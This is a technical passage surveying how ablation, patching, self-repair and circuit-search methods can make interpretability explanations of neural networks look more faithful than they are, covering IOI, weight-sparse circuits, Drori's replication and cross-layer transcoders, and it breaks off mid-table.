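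Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, ran into this problem with small models of Python code. They trained the models with most weights set to zero, so that each component would have few connections and its role would be easier to trace. One task tests whether a model can track a variable's type. The prompt creates a variable as either a set or a string, and the model must later choose between ".add", which suits a set, and "+=", which suits a string. The prompts come in pairs that use the same variable name and differ only in how they create the variable. The name changes from pair to pair.

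In a version of the task where the variable is always called "current", Gao and colleagues traced how a model retrieves the variable's type. A head in layer 4 copies the name "current" to the position where the code sets the variable's initial value. Later, a head in layer 6 uses the name to find that position and copies the type from it. The model therefore relies on the name to retrieve the type, even though the name is the same whether the variable is a set or a string.

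Patching between paired prompts can't detect this dependence. If a circuit omits the components that carry the name, the experimenter replaces their activations with those from the partner prompt, which contain the same name. The later head still finds the right position with help from the omitted components. Gao and colleagues found in early experiments that patching made good scores substantially easier to get, but that the resulting circuits were unsatisfying on close inspection.

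Patching correctly identifies the parts that carry the difference between a set and a string, but the model needs other parts for the task too. Similarly, if two IOI sentences differ only in their names, components that recognize sentence structure will have similar activations on both, so patching between the sentences will tend to miss those components.

Gao and colleagues instead replaced omitted activations with their average over all the code used for training. That average doesn't contain the variable name from the prompt, so a circuit that leaves out the copying step loses the information it needs. In the version where every variable is called "current", an average over only the task's own prompts would still contain the name, and so would an activation from any other prompt in the task.

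They concede that mean ablation is more lenient than causal scrubbing, which would require the circuit to work with any activation the omitted components produce on the training data. In their early results, that requirement was much harder to meet, even without testing what the components inside the circuit represent.

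## How an intervention changes the computation it is meant to test

When an experimenter ablates everything outside a circuit, the components inside it still read from the ablated ones, so the choice of replacement values affects them too. They may receive inputs that no real text would produce. The score therefore depends partly on how well the circuit works with those replacements.

Suppose one head gives the right answer 95 percent of the time, but its output is multiplied by a signal from another component, which stays close to 1 on every input. A cruder head gives the right answer 70 percent of the time and doesn't depend on that signal. A researcher compares two circuits, each with one of these heads intact and everything else ablated. Zero ablation sets the signal to 0, which makes the better head's output 0, so the circuit with the cruder head scores higher. Mean ablation keeps the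 signal close to 1 and reverses the ranking.

### Zero, mean and resampled activations

Mean ablation can also improve performance by chance. Redwood Research imagines a network that predicts a number and contains a component irrelevant to the inputs being studied. The network happens to give larger answers when this component is set to its average value. Training never corrected this because the component never takes that value on a real input.

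For example, a component might output +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the next layer might subtract 1.5 times the square of that output. The square is always 1, so the layer always subtracts 1.5, and the rest of the network has learned to compensate. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average, 0, so the layer subtracts nothing and every prediction rises by 1.5.

On inputs where the network guesses 2 too low, mean ablation reduces the squared error from 4 to 0.25. This gives a score above 100 percent, which can mask the error from a real omission. On inputs where the network guesses 2 too high, mean ablation raises the squared error from 4 to 12.25, so the component looks important. Zero ablation has the same effect here because the average is zero. Resampling only swaps +1 for −1, so the error stays at 4, as it should for a component that doesn't matter.

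Even when a component does carry useful information, an ablation may not remove it. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, paired true statements with false ones that differ in a single attribute. If a component has the value a on one statement and a′ on its partner, and the experimenter replaces it with v, they define the dose as

λ = (2v − a − a′) / (a − a′)

A dose of 1 leaves the component as it was, 0 removes the distinction between true and false, and −1 gives the component the value it has for the other statement in the pair. If the values are 3 for the true statement and 1 for the false one, zero ablation has a dose of −2, which pushes the component well past its value for the false statement. If the values are 2.1 and 1.9, the dose is −20. Mean ablation changes the component less, but its dose also differs tenfold between the pairs. With a dataset average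 of 2.2, the dose is 0.2 for the first pair and 2 for the second, so it removes most of the signal in one case and doubles it in the other.

Zero and mean ablation also remove a component's variation, which can itself change how the rest of the network behaves. Redwood's example is a network trained with dropout, which switches off random components during training so that the network learns to work without them. The network normally relies on components M1 and M2, but if M2 outputs zero, M3 takes over and does almost as well. If M2's average output is zero, zero and mean ablation both have the same effect as dropout, so M3 takes over and the false hypothesis that M2 is irrelevant scores close to 100 percent. Resampling keeps M2 active but gives it the wrong content, so M3 stays inactive and performance falls.

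Resampling also has problems, because it can put real activations into a combination that never occurs naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric argument for this. Suppose the activations of two neurons, plotted against each other, fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first neuron's value from the point (1, 0) and the second's from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it lies 1.41 from the centre. Every such mixture stays inside the natural region only if that region is a box aligned with the axes.

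Like patching between paired prompts, resampling also preserves anything the inputs have in common. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* illustrates this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program rather than trained. The transformer computes the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which doesn't vary between texts. Zero ablation deletes the positions and breaks the program, which implies that the connection belongs to the circuit. Resampling replaces each position with an identical one, so the output doesn't change and the connection appears to be outside the circuit.

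Three automated search methods that used resampling seemed to make mistakes on this model because the answer key listed the connections needed under zero ablation. All three recovered the circuit perfectly when scored against a key based on resampling. So even researchers who know the whole program must choose an ablation before they can say which connections the circuit contains.

### Self-repair

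Something like Redwood's dropout example happens in ordinary language models. When an experimenter ablates a component, later components often compensate by changing their output. This is called self-repair, and it can make an important component look unimportant.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for individual attention heads in several families of models, using ordinary pretraining text. They compared two quantities. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds straight to the logit of the correct next word, ignoring anything later components do with it. The other quantity is how much that logit actually changes when they resample the head. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and losing it costs only 0.2, then

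self-repair = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

Part of this comes from normalization, which nobody would think of as a backup. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the sum of its components' outputs by a factor S that grows with the size of that sum. Ablating a useful head usually makes the sum smaller, so the network divides by a smaller factor, S′, and everything else gets larger:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

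Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5, or −0.21, so a 2 percent change in scale offsets more than half of the head's effect. If the ratio were 1.05, the logit would rise by about 0.23, and removing a head that supports the correct word would appear to help. Rushing and Nanda saw zero ablation raise the correct logit in this way. They examined one head on the words where it mattered most, and the ratio was above 1 on 91 percent of those words with resampling, 99 percent with mean ablation and 100 percent with zero ablation. They estimate that, across many layers, normalization offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct effect, but they regard this as a rough guide.

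Another part comes from inhibitory components. If an early head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, the two together add 0.3x. Ablating the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3x, even though the neuron hasn't taken over the head's function.

Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair was very noisy, varying greatly from word to word and sometimes exceeding the head's original effect. They concluded that it probably has no single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues disagree. They think that what looks like a backup component switching on is usually a component that was already suppressing the output and now suppresses it less. To test this, they varied the strength of the intervention gradually. A backup component would stay flat until the signal fell below some level, while a suppressing component should weaken in proportion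 to the signal.

Of the 81 later directions studied (each a neuron or a similar unit with a fixed effect on the output), 68 responded reliably, 52 of them by opposing the ablated component. The responses were roughly linear in the dose, and lines fitted at three doses predicted the responses at two others with a median error of 9 percent of each direction's range. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach fitted the pattern, and all seven opposed the ablated component.

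Uneven doses could well explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw. But Ahmad and colleagues' main experiment covers a single true-or-false task, and they chose directions that clearly promote or suppress words about truth. They also attribute at most 4.5 percent of the response they checked to normalization, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate, presumably in part because giving a component its partner's value, unlike deleting it, need not shrink the total. Their result makes brakes a likely explanation for much of self-repair, but not all of it.

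Whatever the cause, the effect on a score can be large. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in its set-up, GPT-2 small prefers the right name in IOI sentences by 2.57 logits. Ablating all three name movers, the heads that copy that name to the output, reduces this preference by only 0.28 logits. The hypothesis that the name movers are irrelevant and everything else matters would therefore recover 89 percent of the logit difference, compared with 87 percent for the published circuit in a different set-up.

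Rushing and Nanda argue that researchers only need to know whether a component matters to find a circuit, and that a few components matter so much more than the rest that they should stand out even after partial repair. This is reasonable for ordinary text, where repair is usually incomplete. The argument is weaker for the narrow tasks on which researchers typically study circuits, because repair there can sometimes be complete, as Rushing and Nanda accept.

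Gong and colleagues' remedy is to measure each head's effect before and after removing the name movers, and to look for heads whose effect grows. This method ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time. The best method that used only the intact model did so 67 percent of the time. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure dropped to about 40 percent, so the method seems to find backups for particular heads. It can't find the name movers, so a researcher has to supply them.

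### Three scores for the IOI circuit

The 87 percent came from a fairly permissive test. Alexandre Variengien, one of the researchers who first described the circuit, later ran two causal scrubbing experiments on it, and the scores were much lower.

| Test | Replacement activations | What the test leaves intact | Logit difference recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | Averages over sentences with three unrelated names | The circuit's heads, every block of neurons, and all routes between them | 87% |
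| Scrubbing, experiment 1 | A sentence with the same template and random names | The circuit's stated connections between heads, passing through any block of neurons | 50% (spread 57) |
| Scrubbing, experiment 2 | As above | Only direct connections between the circuit's heads, plus listed routes from the words to certain heads | 22% (spread 64) |

The original test ablates whole heads, so each head in the circuit can use the output of every earlier head in the circuit, whether or not the hypothesis connects them. For example, a name mover can use an induction head's output even if the circuit diagram shows no direct link between them. Experiment 1 removes these extra connections by treating each head's queries, keys and values separately and giving each real information only along the routes in the diagram. It still lets information pass through any block of neurons, because the original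 research made no claims about those blocks.

Experiment 2 also removes most of that freedom. The only connections it keeps between the circuit's heads are direct ones. The name movers' keys and values can also use the output of the first block of neurons at the positions of the two names, and some earlier heads keep all their paths from the input words. Everything else comes from the sentence with random names.

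The spreads are standard deviations across 100 sentences, so each average has a standard error of about 6 points, and the difference between 50 and 22 is unlikely to be chance. But scores for individual sentences vary widely. If they follow a bell curve, the scrubbed model gives the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in about a fifth of sentences in experiment 1 and over a third in experiment 2, compared with fewer than 1 percent for the intact model.

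Variengien suspected that resampling was more destructive here than mean ablation, and that testing routes was stricter than testing heads. Variengien thought less of the explanation after seeing the results, but did not seriously question the original claims. The circuit was probably still among the best small sets of routes for explaining the task, though many other routes that nobody could describe briefly probably mattered too.

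That seems a fair reading, but a finer test is not always stricter. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* varied the test one choice at a time. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, but ablating connections instead of whole heads gave higher ones. When the test ablated connections and followed the word positions named in the hypothesis, the median score was well over 100 percent, even though this version best matches what the original researchers claimed. The score also rose with the number of sentences used to calculate the averages, which was about seven per template in the original test.

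### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Researchers could still use scores to choose between circuits if changing the ablation shifted every circuit's score by the same amount. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* tests whether they can on four tasks in trained language models, including IOI, and ten tasks in small models built to contain known circuits.

The researchers started with the known circuit for each task and made variants of the same size by replacing some of its components with others from outside the circuit. Some variants differed by a single component and others by up to 75 percent. The researchers then measured two things for each circuit.

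- **Faithfulness** is the closeness of the circuit's output probabilities to the intact model's, measured by KL divergence on 100 prompts under resampling, mean or zero ablation.
- **Held-out agreement** is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the intact model on 100 other prompts, always under resampling. (For the task of comparing years, it is how often the answer is correct.)

A pair is misranked if the circuit with lower agreement has higher faithfulness. The misranking rates below are for pairs of variants in the four language-model tasks.

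| Task | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Comparing years | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Completing Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Predicting acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

For comparing years, choosing between two circuits by their faithfulness under zero ablation was slightly worse than choosing at random. In the pairs this misranked, the circuit with the better score was right 25.5 percentage points less often on average.

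Part of the pattern follows from the design, because agreement always uses resampling, which gives faithfulness under resampling an advantage over the other two. If the researchers had measured agreement under mean ablation, the mean column might well have looked better. The table shows that which circuits look good depends on the ablation, but it doesn't show that resampling is the most trustworthy.

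The resampling column is the fairest test because both measures use the same ablation. Its errors are mostly small. Across the four tasks, the median misranked pair differed by 1 percentage point in agreement, and only 333 of 2,879 differed by 5 or more. Resampling also misranked 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs of circuits found by automated search, but those pairs differed by only 0.9 to 2 points on average. The errors were larger with zero ablation, where 10,607 of 16,234 misranked pairs of variants differed by at least 5 points.

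To find out why misranking happens, the researchers chose 100 misranked pairs of circuits, half of them from resampling. The two circuits in each pair had to differ by at least 0.5 points in agreement and be misranked on both sets of prompts. The researchers then reran the circuits unchanged, but gave some of the excluded connections their normal activations from the intact model. They tried up to 50 selections of connections for each pair, and counted a success only if the same selection corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts.

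This corrected 96 of the 100 rankings, including 49 of the 50 from resampling. In 60 cases, it was enough to restore about 5 percent of the groups of connections, typically those into a single component. That fits the idea that a circuit can lose the comparison because it depends on a few inputs that the ablation disrupted, as the better head did in the opening example.

Still, 50 attempts give many chances to change a close result. The 96 successes are weaker evidence if the same search would often overturn a correct ranking. As the researchers acknowledge, restored activations may also contain information that helps with the answer, so restoring them can do more than repair the circuit's surroundings.

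They also acknowledge that held-out agreement tests only whether a circuit behaves like the model under resampling, not whether it works in the same way. The published circuit for completing Python documentation agreed with its model only 34 percent of the time, and three of the four search methods found circuits that did better on average. Those circuits may be closer to the real mechanism, or they may just be better at producing the right answers when the rest of the model's activations come from another prompt.

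### Patching along a direction

Researchers also make claims about parts of an activation. A layer's activation is a list of numbers, and a feature may correspond to a direction, meaning a particular weighted combination of them. To patch along a direction, the experimenter changes only how far the activation extends that way. If v is a direction of length 1, and p and p′ are the lengths of the original and source activations along it, then

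patched activation = original activation + (p′ − p) v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that such a patch can succeed by a route that the network doesn't normally use. Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x. It has three neurons, with activations (x, 0, x), and its output is

y = 0 × h1 + 2 × h2 + 1 × h3

Only h3 carries the number to the output. The output does not depend on h1, and h2 is always 0, although changing it would affect the output.

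We now patch along the direction that combines h1 and h2 equally, from an input of 5 into an input of 1. This changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the direction carried the number. But the patch produced this output by spreading the difference in h1 between the inputs across both neurons, which activated h2. Patching h1 and h2 completely, instead of along one direction, would give (5, 0, 1) and leave the output at 1.

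The same problem occurs in causal scrubbing. To express the hypothesis that one direction matters, Redwood Research splits an activation into the part along that direction and the rest, and scrubbing then resamples the rest. If the reference input is 5 and the rest comes from an input of 1, the activations are again (3, 2, 1) and the output is 5. The output is right for every pair of inputs, so the hypothesis recovers 100 percent of the loss even though it treats h3, the only neuron that matters, as irrelevant. Comparing outputs doesn't reveal the error, since they are identical.

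Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. The IOI circuit passes on which of the two names came first, and the name movers use this to find the right one. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the model's answer as intended. They ran DAS on the neurons of layer 8, which the original IOI research had found unimportant, and on the residual stream after that layer, the running total of everything the model has computed so far at that position. The table gives the average fall in the logit difference. A fall of 100 percent removes the preference for the right name, and a larger fall reverses it.

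| What the patch changes | Layer 8 neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of that direction that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Makelov and colleagues found that the direction in the residual stream works about as well whichever way they patched it. The direction in the neurons loses most of its effect without the part that later components can't read, and replacing all the neurons has a slightly negative effect. They could also find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, which makes it hard to believe that the patch reveals something the layer learned.

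Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They argue that activations naturally vary in ways that later weights ignore, so even a genuine representation will usually have a part that doesn't affect the output. They apply the check from the middle row of the table to h3 in the small network, the direction that everyone agrees is genuine. Keeping only the part that affects the output leaves 20 percent of the effect, and the patched network outputs 1.8 instead of 5, so the check seems to reject the right answer.

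This calculation depends on whether we rescale the part of the direction that the output reads. That part is shorter than the original direction, and Wu and colleagues leave it that way, but Makelov and colleagues' formula requires a direction of length 1. If we rescale it, the patch on h3 keeps its full effect and the network outputs 5. The patch along the misleading direction gives the same output, because a network with one output reads only one direction, and both patches reduce to it. The check can't distinguish the two patches in this network, with or without rescaling. A real layer has hundreds of readable directions, so the check can be more informative there, but the example shows that it isn't a definition of a genuine feature.

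Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. Patching along the neuron direction changed the model's answer only 4.2 percent of the time, compared with 74.8 percent for the residual stream, and they would count that as finding nothing. A large percentage fall in the logit difference can reflect a tiny change in the model's probabilities. If the model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers this to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50 percent. Makelov and colleagues had defended this measure by arguing that several components often contribute to the same task, so one that consistently shifts the model halfway towards a different answer is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

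The two sides disagree less about GPT-2 than about the word "illusion." Wu and colleagues reproduced the 4 percent result and concluded that the layer's neurons hold hardly any information about name position, so it would have been wrong to take the 46.7 percent as evidence that they do. But Wu and colleagues are right that the patch shows this direction can influence the network's answer. Makelov and colleagues also concede that, in the small network, choosing h3 as the genuine carrier is artificial, because rotating the axes would give the misleading direction the same role.

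Grant and colleagues similarly consider an unnatural activation harmless if later layers ignore whatever is unnatural about it, and harmful if it opens a route that the network doesn't normally use. Whether it is harmful also depends on the claim being tested, so a patch may be good evidence about what controls an answer but poor evidence about how the network reaches it. As a partial remedy, they add a penalty to DAS that keeps patched activations close to natural ones. In a language model with seven billion parameters, this reduced the gap between patched and natural activations without making the patches less accurate.

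The direction used in an intervention may not represent the feature in question, even if the resulting activations look natural. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) fitted a direction to the option named in a misleading hint, then fitted a second direction the same way after scrambling the labels. In the model where the first direction had its largest effect, the second reproduced 61 to 76 percent of that effect.

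## Explanations optimised to score well

A direction fitted to scrambled labels can still change a model's answers, because the fitting procedure adjusts the direction until it has the desired effect. An algorithm that searches for a whole circuit can produce a wrong explanation in a similar way. A wrong circuit is more likely to score well if an algorithm chose it as the best of a great many than if a researcher proposed it and tested it alone, because the search tends to find whichever wrong circuits happen to score well.

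A network with 1,000 nodes contains about 8 trillion different circuits of five nodes. If only one in a million of them scored well for the wrong reasons, there would still be about 8 million such circuits to find.

A search for a small circuit with a low loss can find one that does a task the full network can't do. Suppose 100 heads contribute to the logit difference between the right and wrong answers, half of them +1 and half −1. The total is zero, so the network gives both answers the same probability. The search can keep five of the +1 heads and ablate the other 95. The logit difference is then 5, and the circuit gives the right answer a probability of 0.993.

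A search that minimises the loss on a task optimises for a circuit that can do the task, whether or not the network does it that way. Comparing the circuit's outputs with the network's would rule out the five heads, but not a circuit that reaches the network's answers by other steps.

### Learning which parts to keep

In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues use gradient-based optimisation to choose which edges to keep in a circuit. Their method recovered the known circuits in two models compiled from programs, so optimisation doesn't always lead to the wrong answer. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) also optimises the constants that replace ablated activations, which produced smaller circuits with lower loss than earlier ablation methods did. If even the best constant hurts performance, the component's variation must matter, but if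 the loss stays low, the chosen constants may be part of the reason.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the network itself easier to search. They trained models similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, and they gradually reduced the number of weights they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

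They then looked for a circuit for each of 20 tasks, in which the model chooses between two possible continuations of a piece of code. The nodes are very small, such as a single neuron or one number in an attention head's query. Each node has a switch that the search can turn off, which freezes the node at its average activation over the training code. The search minimises

task loss + c × (number of nodes kept)

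where c sets the price of a node. An on-off switch has no useful gradient, so the search calculates one as if the switch were a smooth curve. The researchers then adjust the number of nodes until the circuit just reaches a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.86 for the correct continuation.

Gao and colleagues also rescale and shift each circuit's final logits to reduce the loss, because the circuits often have the wrong level of confidence. They say it is unclear whether this is justified in general. They then tune the settings of the pruning search over 256 runs for each combination of model and task, and keep the best circuit. The first runs usually gave poor results, and the later ones were much better.

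This search measures loss against the correct answers, not the intact model's outputs. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), a study of vision models, warns that a circuit trained on labels instead of the model's own decisions can follow rules that the model doesn't use.

### How good the sparse circuits are

Circuits from the sparse models had roughly 16 times fewer edges than circuits from ordinary, dense models with a similar loss on the training data. One of the smallest circuits, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, closes a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early block of neurons produces two signals at the opening mark. One is positive for any quotation mark, while the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string.

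Gao and colleagues also ablated each circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact, and performance on the task fell sharply. This shows that the model needs those nodes, but not that each node has the same function in the model as in the circuit.

Their work on nested lists gives better evidence about the model itself. The model has to decide whether to close one list or two. In the proposed circuit, one head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. Suppose the signal is 1 at each open bracket and 0 elsewhere. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 in a text of 10 tokens but only 0.05 in a text of 40, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. When the researchers tried long lists, the unpruned model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. The researchers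 could also cause the opposite mistake by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list.

These are successful predictions about the network, on inputs unlike those used for pruning. We would not expect them from a circuit that merely happened to do the task. But Gao and colleagues interpreted circuits by hand for only three tasks, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. To simplify the nested-list circuit, they also removed some apparently redundant nodes and scaled up others to compensate. They warn that this can hide features that share components, though they thought it was harmless here.

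They acknowledge that their circuits are "not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing". Causal scrubbing is stricter than mean ablation about the omitted nodes, and it also requires activations with the same supposed meaning to be interchangeable. They checked this second requirement by forcing every node in a circuit to take one of two values, which preserved performance on some tasks but not others. A failure doesn't always mean the explanation is wrong, since one node in the nested-list circuit seems to have three meaningful values (outside a list, inside one, and inside a nested one).

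Gao and colleagues argue that mean ablation is nonetheless unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is. Mean ablation can push activations outside their natural range, but they expect this to harm performance much more often than it helps. That expectation is reasonable for a circuit chosen without looking at its score, but much less reassuring here, because the search selects circuits by their score and will favour the rare ones that the ablation helps.

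### Drori's replication

In February 2026, Jacob Drori, in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on a smaller scale and argued that this had happened. Drori trained models with two layers on simple children's stories and pruned them for three tasks:

- choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, as in "when leo ran to the beach, he"
- a simplified version of IOI, as in "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him"
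- deciding whether a sentence ends in a full stop or a question mark.

The main result mostly held up. Sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on the first two tasks, but on the third only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable. Drori then tested whether the circuits matched the models they came from.

The first test used a nonsense task, in which the "correct" next word was "is" after a sentence opening that contained a male name and "when" after one that contained a female name. Nothing in the training stories would teach a model to write "when leo went to the woods, is". Pruning nevertheless found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the required word a probability of around 95 percent or more. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, which is somewhat reassuring. Part of the nonsense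 circuit may also be genuine, since the model has other uses for a name's gender, but the path from gender to "is" or "when" looks like a product of the pruning.

Drori next compared attention patterns. In the intact model, one head attends from the last word to the name, as expected if it retrieves the name's gender. The pronoun circuit includes this head but none of the nodes that determine where it attends, so its attention is spread evenly over the sentence. The circuit still works because it keeps only value nodes that respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so an even average of their values contains little except information about the name. The circuit therefore does the task without the step in which the intact model locates the name.

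This example also shows the limits of ablating a circuit to see whether the model needs it. The value nodes probably carry gender information in the intact model too, so removing them would probably damage the model. The circuit could pass that check and still be a false account of how the head works.

In other circuits, individual nodes behave differently after pruning. One responds to female names after pruning but to male names in the intact model. In the IOI circuit, another tracks the gender of the first name, but in the intact model its activation on the last word of the sentence doesn't depend on that name. A third separates questions from statements only after pruning. A researcher who labelled these nodes by their behaviour in the circuit would misdescribe the intact model.

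The last test used sentences in which both people had the same gender. In all the IOI sentences used for pruning, the two people had different genders, so a circuit could find the right pronoun by matching the first name, which is the real task, or by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name. The intact model can't have been relying on the second rule, because it gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 when the genders were the same, compared with 0.89 when they were different.

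Drori pruned this model 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss of 0.15. Many of the resulting circuits followed the second rule, giving the right pronoun a probability near zero when the genders matched.

This happened partly because the two rules give the same answer on every sentence in the pruning data, so no score on those sentences could distinguish them. But the intact model had learned something closer to the first rule from other text. The search discarded that knowledge because it made no difference to the score. A researcher who ran the search once might have got either explanation, depending on the random seed.

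### Help from normalization

Normalization, which can mask the effect of ablating a single head, also accounts for some of these small circuits. A pruned model has a smaller running total of activations, so it divides that total by a smaller factor. Suppose 50 nodes each add 0.1 in the direction of the correct word and the total has size 10, so the signal after division is 5/10, or 0.5. A circuit with only five of these nodes has a signal of 0.5 before division, and if pruning has also reduced the size of the total to 1, the signal is still 0.5 after division. The circuit looks complete although it leaves out nine-tenths of the nodes that support the answer.

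Drori tested this by making the pruned model use the intact model's normalisation factors. The circuits needed to reach a given loss became much larger. In the model from the last test, they also generalised better to sentences where the genders matched. In a smaller model they generalised worse, which surprised Drori. Using the intact model's factors therefore does not solve the whole problem.

### What the replication leaves open

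The replication doesn't show that the published circuits are wrong. Drori pruned with zero ablation, which usually gave smaller circuits than the mean ablation that Gao and colleagues used. Drori later thought that mean ablation might have been more faithful, but with it, even a circuit for matching pronouns to names would have needed about 100 nodes. Drori's models were also much shallower and processed stories instead of code. Drori concluded that the pruning algorithm is flawed, but did not extend the criticism to training with sparse weights.

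One commenter on the post was surprised by the difference, since their own group had generally found that mean ablation gives the smaller circuits, but called the evidence about changed roles "very crisp". Gao and colleagues presented their paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, and their abstract still describes the validation as considerably rigorous. Their best reply to this kind of criticism is still the long-list prediction, because it concerns the unpruned model.

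Drori also mentions earlier work in which similar methods found circuits that did well on vision tasks in networks with random weights. A commenter objected that searching enough random pieces of metal will eventually turn up a usable screw, but this doesn't mean that looking at a screw tells you nothing about its purpose. The objection is fair as far as it goes. A trained network may well contain circuits that training produced, but finding a circuit by search is weaker evidence that it is one of them.

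Another commenter had seen similar results when pruning a different kind of graph. Ablating many nodes at once lets a search choose important nodes whose effects cancel in just the way needed to produce the right answer. Drori tried to measure how much this matters in a given circuit by checking whether the circuits contained the 20 nodes whose individual removal hurt the model most. All the circuits did badly, but many of the missing nodes seemed to do little more than keep activations in their usual range, so Drori didn't trust the measure.

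### Transcoders

Researchers can also train a substitute for part of a network instead of choosing among its existing components. A transcoder takes the input to a block of neurons and learns to predict the block's output using a large set of features. A training penalty keeps all but a few features inactive on any one input. The features are often easier to interpret than neurons, and researchers can trace circuits through them, though strictly speaking these circuits are in the substitute, not the original network.

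Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, warns that the substitute may compute the same output by a different mechanism. Researchers' earlier tools only described what activations contained, so a poor description might be unhelpful but would not misrepresent the computation. A transcoder is meant to describe the computation itself, so a poor one can misrepresent it. Olah thinks researchers underestimated this change when they began using transcoders.

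Olah's example is a layer that takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. Writing ReLU(x) for x if it is positive and 0 otherwise, the layer computes

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

for each number separately. A transcoder trained on random lists finds these two features for each number. Olah then made one particular list, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), account for about 5 percent of the training data. The transcoder now also learned a feature that recognises this list and outputs it whole, although the layer treats the list like any other. The penalty explains why. One feature for the whole list is cheaper than three features for its three nonzero numbers.

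A simple version of the memorised feature is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), added to each of the first three outputs. On the repeated list it equals 1, which is correct for all three. But if we lower x₁ to 0.8, the layer outputs 0.8, 1 and 1, while this feature gives 0.8 for all three.

This suggests comparing the outputs and also the Jacobian, which is the table of how the outputs respond to small changes in the inputs. Olah added a penalty for differences between the layer's and the transcoder's Jacobians, and the memorised feature disappeared. Olah presents the idea with low confidence and doesn't think that a transcoder for a real model should match the Jacobian exactly, because features that share neurons create many small responses that nobody needs to explain. A transcoder might also keep the penalty low by using features that have large weights but are barely active.

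Olah saw one reason to expect only limited divergence. A transcoder for a single layer has to match the network's state after that layer. Similarly, two sorting programs with the same contents in memory after every step would probably be the same program.

### Turning two steps into one

That safeguard is weaker for cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer but can write to the outputs of that layer and every later one. Anthropic introduced them because several consecutive layers may build up the same feature, and a circuit is simpler if it lists that feature only once. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), by Georg Lange and colleagues, shows that writing to later layers also lets a transcoder skip real steps in the model's computation.

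They built a network by hand that calculates, in two steps, whether a differs from b and c differs from d, or (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is +1 or −1.

1. The first layer compares the inputs within each pair. It has four neurons: e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1) and h = ReLU(d − c − 1). If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1 and f is 0. If a and b are equal, both are 0.
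2. The second layer combines the results in one neuron, i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1). This is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features available at each layer. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but it used eight features at the first layer and none at the second. Four of these features each recognised one of the four inputs for which the answer is "true", and wrote the final answer directly into the second layer's output. The other four helped fill in the intermediate values.

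We can write a simplified version of this shortcut as

i = ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) + ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3) + ReLU(b − a + c − d − 3) + ReLU(b − a − c + d − 3)

Each term takes the original inputs and is 1 for exactly one combination of them. The sum is right for all 16 combinations, but no term uses e, f, g or h.

| Input (a, b, c, d) | Network's answer | Shortcut's answer |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 | 1 |
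| (1, −1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1), with e, f, g and h hidden from the second layer | 0 | 1 |
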